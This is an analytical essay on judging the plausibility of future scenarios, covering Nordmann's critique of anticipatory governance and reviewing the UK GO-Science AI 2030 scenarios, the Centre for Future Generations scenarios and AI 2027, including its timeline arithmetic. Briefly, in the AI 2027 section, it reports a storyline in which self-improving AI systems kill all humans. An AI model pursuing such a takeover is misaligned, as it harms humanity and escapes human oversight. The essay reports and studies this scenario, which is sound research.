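The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, in *(Im)Plausibility2*, doubts that people can judge the plausibility of a future world. He starts with a finer scale than usual, running from the logically possible through the physically possible, the technically possible, the feasible, the plausible and the probable to the real. Time travel breaks no law of nature in his scheme, but it is technically impossible. Horse-drawn buses are feasible, since cities once relied on them, but they are not plausible today. A plausible event is feasible and easy to imagine, so that we would not be "terribly surprised" if it happened, which is close to Shackle's test.

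Such judgements are difficult about the present world and harder about a future one, because people have to judge both what is plausible in that world and how plausible it is that the world will arrive. Nordmann calls this plausibility squared. His example is a future in which machines can read minds. It is plausible that the police in that world would arrest people before they commit crimes, but this is not evidence that anyone will ever build the machines. The person judging would also have changed by then, along with everyone else's values. Nordmann thinks that nobody can adopt that later point of view, and that judging the future by today's values is paternalistic.

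He suggests two ways to repair such a claim. The first is to delete the word *future*, treat the story as an imagined alternative to the present, and ask whether anyone would want it. The second is to keep only what follows directly from current research. This would eliminate many claims, and he suspects it should eliminate all of them.

In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, Nordmann extends the argument to anticipatory governance. He objects to treating a transformed world as something people can foresee and manage, because this encourages an illusion of control over history. It can also distract people. On his account, policymakers missed the rise of fracking, an old idea, because they expected new science to decide the energy mix. He has no objection to acting on rising sea levels, or to firefighters training for an aircraft hitting a nuclear power plant, since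 they are preparing for an accident in the world they know.

The fracking example only partly supports Nordmann, since a broader set of scenarios might have included an old technique that had become profitable. His charge of paternalism is also hard to act on, because people alive now will choose the pipes, laws and power stations that their successors inherit, whether or not they try to imagine those successors' lives. Nordmann reports that David Guston, Selin's co-author on anticipatory governance, fears that an "ethical ostrich" who hides from the future may help perpetuate present injustices. Guston sees speculation as an exercise of freedom, whereas Nordmann thinks it can make people feel bound to whatever technology brings.

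Another reply is that Nordmann is really criticizing prediction, since anticipatory governance does not claim to know the future. He foresaw this reply, and his criticism covers even tentative knowledge of what might come. Boenink (2013), in *Anticipating the future of technology and society by way of (plausible) scenarios*, asks how far his criticism applies to scenarios about technology and ethics, and whether aiming for plausibility makes them more open to it or less. It could do either, since readers may mistake a single plausible scenario for the future that is coming, but are less likely to do so when given several that contradict one another.

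Nordmann's repairs are useful even if one rejects his conclusion. The brain chip scene in NanoFutures depended on knowledge of memory that scientists did not have, so it works better as an imagined alternative, and people can still say whether they would want such a chip. The sewer scene passes the second test more easily, because agencies already sampled sewage and sequencing was getting cheaper. It also shows how hard it is to separate the known world from a transformed one. A city could move in small steps from testing sewage for a virus to tracing its residents, with no point at which a different world began.

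## Using plausibility to build and judge scenarios of AI

Selin has done little work on AI. Neither her curriculum vitae nor Arizona State University's list of her publications includes a study of AI scenarios. Her curriculum vitae does list a 2016 workshop at Intel's headquarters, which she developed with the Intel strategist Luciano Oviedo for about 80 technology companies. Over a day and a half, participants used scenario methods to explore autonomous driving and "connected workers".

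Others have taken a similar approach to AI. *Anticipating Impacts* (2023) uses scenario writing to explore how generative AI could affect the news, and aims for plausibility because nobody can predict the future. The rest of this section applies Selin's questions to the best-known AI scenarios, which goes beyond anything she has published.

### How the British government chose its scenarios

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) advises the British government. In 2023 it wrote five scenarios of AI in 2030, working quickly to have them ready for that November's AI Safety Summit. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) sets out the method:

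1. The staff identified 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five critical ones: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation.
2. For each critical uncertainty they described two extreme but plausible outcomes, which gave 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations.
3. They tested the outcomes against each other in pairs and removed the combinations that seemed especially implausible or incoherent. This left 13, and experts voted to help choose the five that were most diverse and interesting.
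4. They wrote a full story for each of the five.

The pairwise test saves a lot of work, but each judgement has a large effect. For example, if a group decides that low capability can't go with heavy use, it removes 8 of the 32 combinations, whatever the other three outcomes are. Anyone who copies the method should therefore record the rejected pairs. GO-Science's account of its method gives only the totals.

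GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June, treats job losses as a separate uncertainty and scores all six from 1 to 5. This allows 5⁶, or 15,625, possible profiles. GO-Science wrote up five:

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
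| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score for distribution means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier and that people can easily access the best systems. The scores are rough. Slow Burn, for instance, scores 3 for distribution in the main text and 2 in an annex.

GO-Science revised its 2023 scenarios after new research, workshops and peer review, rather than searching the 15,625 profiles for the best five. "AI Disappoints" became "Slow Burn" because AI no longer seemed likely to disappoint conclusively. "AI Wild West" became "Open Frontier", and its capability score fell from 3 to 1. GO-Science merged two scenarios about dangerous advanced AI into "Take-Off", which made room for the more hopeful "Augmented Growth". It reports no second round of elimination or voting,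 so the hurried choice of 2023 still influences which futures British officials consider.

GO-Science treats the likelihood of each scenario as outside the scope of its work. It argues that people facing deep uncertainty don't even know the range of possibilities, and that more data or probability calculations can't resolve this. A 20% chance of Slow Burn would also be hard to interpret, because the scenarios overlap and GO-Science expects the real future to mix them or move from one to another.

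GO-Science still makes some judgements of likelihood. One of its key findings is that the market for the most advanced AI "is expected to remain highly concentrated" until 2030, but in the Open Frontier scenario, many companies and nations compete at the frontier. A careful reader can infer that GO-Science thinks this scenario less likely than some of the others, but it would have been more helpful to say so.

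### Who judged the scenarios plausible

In 2023, GO-Science called a scenario plausible if the experts it consulted generally felt that it could happen. This standard is looser than the one Wiek and colleagues proposed, which requires enough evidence, and it makes the choice of experts very important. GO-Science consulted more than 70, from universities, industry and government. For the update, it names 13 government bodies and 16 outside experts, including Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and the economist Diane Coyle. The list includes no trade union and nobody from a Chinese institution, although several of the scenarios depend on what happens to jobs and on how fast China catches up.

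In the first round, a research company asked members of the public about the risks, opportunities and plausibility of each scenario. GO-Science concedes that this exercise was smaller and quicker than it should have been. Participants put safety above capability and found risks easier to imagine than benefits. GO-Science reports no such exercise for 2026.

The evidence is strongest on the technology. GO-Science cites data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, showing that the length of software tasks the best models can complete about half the time rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. GO-Science sensibly warns that this does not measure messier kinds of work. The social claims have less support. In both Transformation Economy and Take-Off, only half of the people who lose their jobs to AI find new ones. GO-Science reviews research on which jobs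 are exposed to AI, but it does not explain the basis for this figure. NanoFutures had a similar imbalance, since its scientists vetted only the technical side of each scene.

GO-Science also left out some futures for reasons other than plausibility. In 2023 it excluded mostly benign scenarios, because most of its experts thought a good outcome would require new policy, and GO-Science wanted officials to test their own policies. For the same reason, neither set includes any new action by the British government, even though GO-Science called it "implausible" that the government would do nothing before 2030. The scenarios are therefore best read as descriptions of what could happen if Britain did not respond.

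GO-Science generally assumes that people will use AI more as it becomes more capable, but accepts that laws, culture or limited access could prevent this. More seriously, the update left no scenario that explores this possibility. In all five, use scores at least 4 wherever capability scores 3 or more. The 2023 set included "Unpredictable Advanced AI", which scored 5 for capability and 2 for use, but the merger removed it. A department that wants to explore what would happen if hospitals refused to use very capable systems will have to write its own scenario.

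### How quickly a plausible scenario can age

In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI progress slows after 2028, which nobody can check yet. But in both scenarios, AI also still does some things badly in 2030, including "producing novel insights", and evidence from 2026 is already relevant to this.

GO-Science noted emerging signs of progress in this area. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published that summer by the forecasters of the AI Futures Project, cites stronger but preliminary evidence that an AI model, Opus 5, matched human experts in "research taste", roughly the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing.

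This evidence doesn't refute either scenario. The researchers used tasks with checkable answers, and GO-Science already allows for AI outperforming experts in such "verifiable" fields even if progress slows. AI could still be poor at strategy or negotiation in 2030. But if the result also holds for problems whose answers are harder to check, GO-Science will have to rewrite the parts of both scenarios about new ideas.

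In April 2025 the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, finished writing *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios. In one of them, Plateau, developers run short of good data and progress has levelled off by late 2026. According to the same summer update, staff at the AI company Anthropic estimated in surveys that AI sped up their coding 1.25 times and, seven months later, 4 times. The forecasters suspect that the staff overestimate the speed-up, but so large a rise is hard to reconcile with progress that is about to level off. Coding agents were routine in software teams by mid-2026, as Plateau described, and progress could still stall later, but the scenario's timetable already looked doubtful.

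Slow-progress scenarios are still worth keeping. According to GO-Science, the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 set and used only the three higher-capability scenarios, because it took advanced AI as given. This was reasonable for a study of how to govern and deploy such systems. However, a health service that budgets for savings from AI also needs to know what happens if the savings don't arrive, and only a slow-progress scenario tests that. It would be better to date each judgement of plausibility and record which result would overturn it.

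### A set with published rules

CFG built its scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions, one for each factor it kept from an initial list of 25. It chose factors that were important for policy and as independent of each other as possible. The answers can be combined in 512 (2⁹) ways. The team discarded the combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised these with 20 experts to produce five scenarios with two endings each.

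The main advantage of a yes-or-no question is precision. CFG, for example, counts AI research as automated when AI agents can make the whole process at least three times faster. People who disagree about the future can still agree on what would count as reaching that point. But a yes-or-no question hides differences of degree, so a speed-up of 2.9 times counts as no automation at all.

CFG also explains some of its exclusions, so readers can find problems with them. It left out futures in which anyone can download powerful AI models and no large-scale misuse follows, "not because it is unlikely", but because misuse matters more to policymakers. That is a fair choice for a planning exercise, but anyone who reads the scenarios as a survey of what is plausible will get too pessimistic a view of open models.

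Unless there is an international agreement, another rule removes combinations in which one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors while the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. This makes sense if the front-runner is American, but read literally, the rule also excludes a future in which a Chinese company is a year ahead. CFG may not have intended this, and nobody outside the team could have noticed it without the published definitions.

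CFG kept people with direct industry ties out of its expert group to protect its independence from commercial interests, while GO-Science got advice from people who build AI systems. Each choice has a drawback, because companies know more about unreleased models but also have more to gain from a particular story.

The two sets were not produced independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence that both are right. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hamish Hobbs advised both projects, and CFG took the British scenarios as support for its own choice of method. CFG also consulted Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who wrote the third well-known AI scenario, and used that scenario's projections of computing power. As with the overlapping checks in NanoFutures, all three could have the same blind spot.

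### A single storyline with dates

That third scenario is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project in April 2025. It is a detailed story with two endings, backed by quantitative forecasts. In it, AI systems learn to do the work of software engineers and then use that skill to improve themselves. In one ending, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, they kill everyone by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres.

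A single storyline has to answer many questions that a set of scenarios can leave open. AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview with Lifland, covers several, including how many AI companies there will be, whether AI systems will be able to align their successors (make them pursue the intended goals), and whether a misaligned AI would kill people. Each answer makes the whole story less likely, as in the five-step sewage example, but also easier to check.

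*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, by the same people who wrote the story, estimates that AI progress has run at roughly 70–90% of the story's pace. It rates the section on early 2026, about the automation of coding, as very accurate, and the section on mid-2026, in which the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects, as more of a miss. The politics was apparently harder to foresee than the technology. Most scenario sets can't be graded this way because they rarely include predictions for particular months.

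The title *AI 2027* has caused some confusion, because its writers' typical forecast was later than 2027. When the story came out, Lifland's median date for a "superhuman coder" was 2030, while the team's model gave December 2028. (A forecaster thinks an event is equally likely to come before or after the median date.) *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by FutureSearch, which contributed to the forecasts, shows the writers' dates moving later during 2025. By January 2026, according to the Irish Examiner, the writers expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, in 2034.

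AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the summer update moved the forecasts slightly earlier again. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers, which is a somewhat easier standard than the original superhuman coder. The project also now forecasts what will happen if development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowdown. The dates from different years are therefore not strictly comparable.

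The numbers look more exact than they are. The simplest model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up coding at the leading companies, and assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2 in mid-2026, that uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

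But estimates of present uplift vary widely. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR itself thought too low, while staff at Anthropic reported an average of 4. With the other two numbers unchanged, a starting value of 1.2 gives about 33 months and a starting value of 4 gives about 13. People using the model still have to make judgements, but they can see exactly where they make them and how much the result depends on them.

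The story's main drawback for planners is that it prepares people for one course of events. Boenink worries that readers will mistake a single plausible scenario for the future, and the year in this story's title probably makes that mistake more likely. The two endings offer alternatives only for what happens after the story divides.

### Can plausible stories mislead policy?

Many people find it troubling that such stories affect policy at all. *The rise of the futurists*, a critique of scenario use in security policy, describes how futurists switch from probabilistic to "possibilistic" thinking about AI. They ask only whether someone can imagine a danger, instead of how likely it is. An official who hears a frightening and coherent story may then fund a response with money that would have done more good elsewhere.

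The stories also tend to favour particular policies. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares three visions of AI. In the first, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, superhuman AI wipes out humanity unless governments coordinate to control it. In the second, intelligence, energy and abundance grow in a cycle, and in the third, communities build fairer systems. Someone who accepts one of these as the plausible future has already accepted much of its programme. Selin similarly found that speculative promises gave nanotechnology its legitimacy.

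People who use scenarios for stress-testing reply that they don't need to know which future is coming. They ask how a proposed policy would perform in each scenario, then look for changes that would make it work in more of them. GO-Science recommends this to British government departments. For example, someone planning a training scheme for junior accountants could ask whether it would still make sense in Transformation Economy, where entry-level recruitment in many sectors has collapsed. If a cheap change would make the scheme useful in all five futures, the planner can adopt it without deciding which future is most likely.

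This is a good reply when such a change exists, but it doesn't help much with an expensive measure that pays off in only one scenario. Suppose a safeguard costs £100 million and would prevent £1 billion of damage, but only in Take-Off. It is worth buying, on average, if the chance of something like Take-Off is above 10%. Officials who refuse to consider likelihood must still decide whether to buy the safeguard, and either way they will act as if the chance were above or below 10%. They only need to judge which it is, which is often much easier than making a precise estimate.

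It is also unclear how much stress-testing improves decisions. GO-Science reports that departments have used its scenarios widely, but this shows demand for them, not that they improved policy. Avin (2024) considers workshops, scenarios and role-plays perhaps the most promising tools for exploring the future of AI, if they are realistic, integrative and data-driven. A department could test the benefit with fairly little effort by writing down its plan before a scenario exercise, recording what it changed afterwards, and checking a few years later whether the changes had helped.
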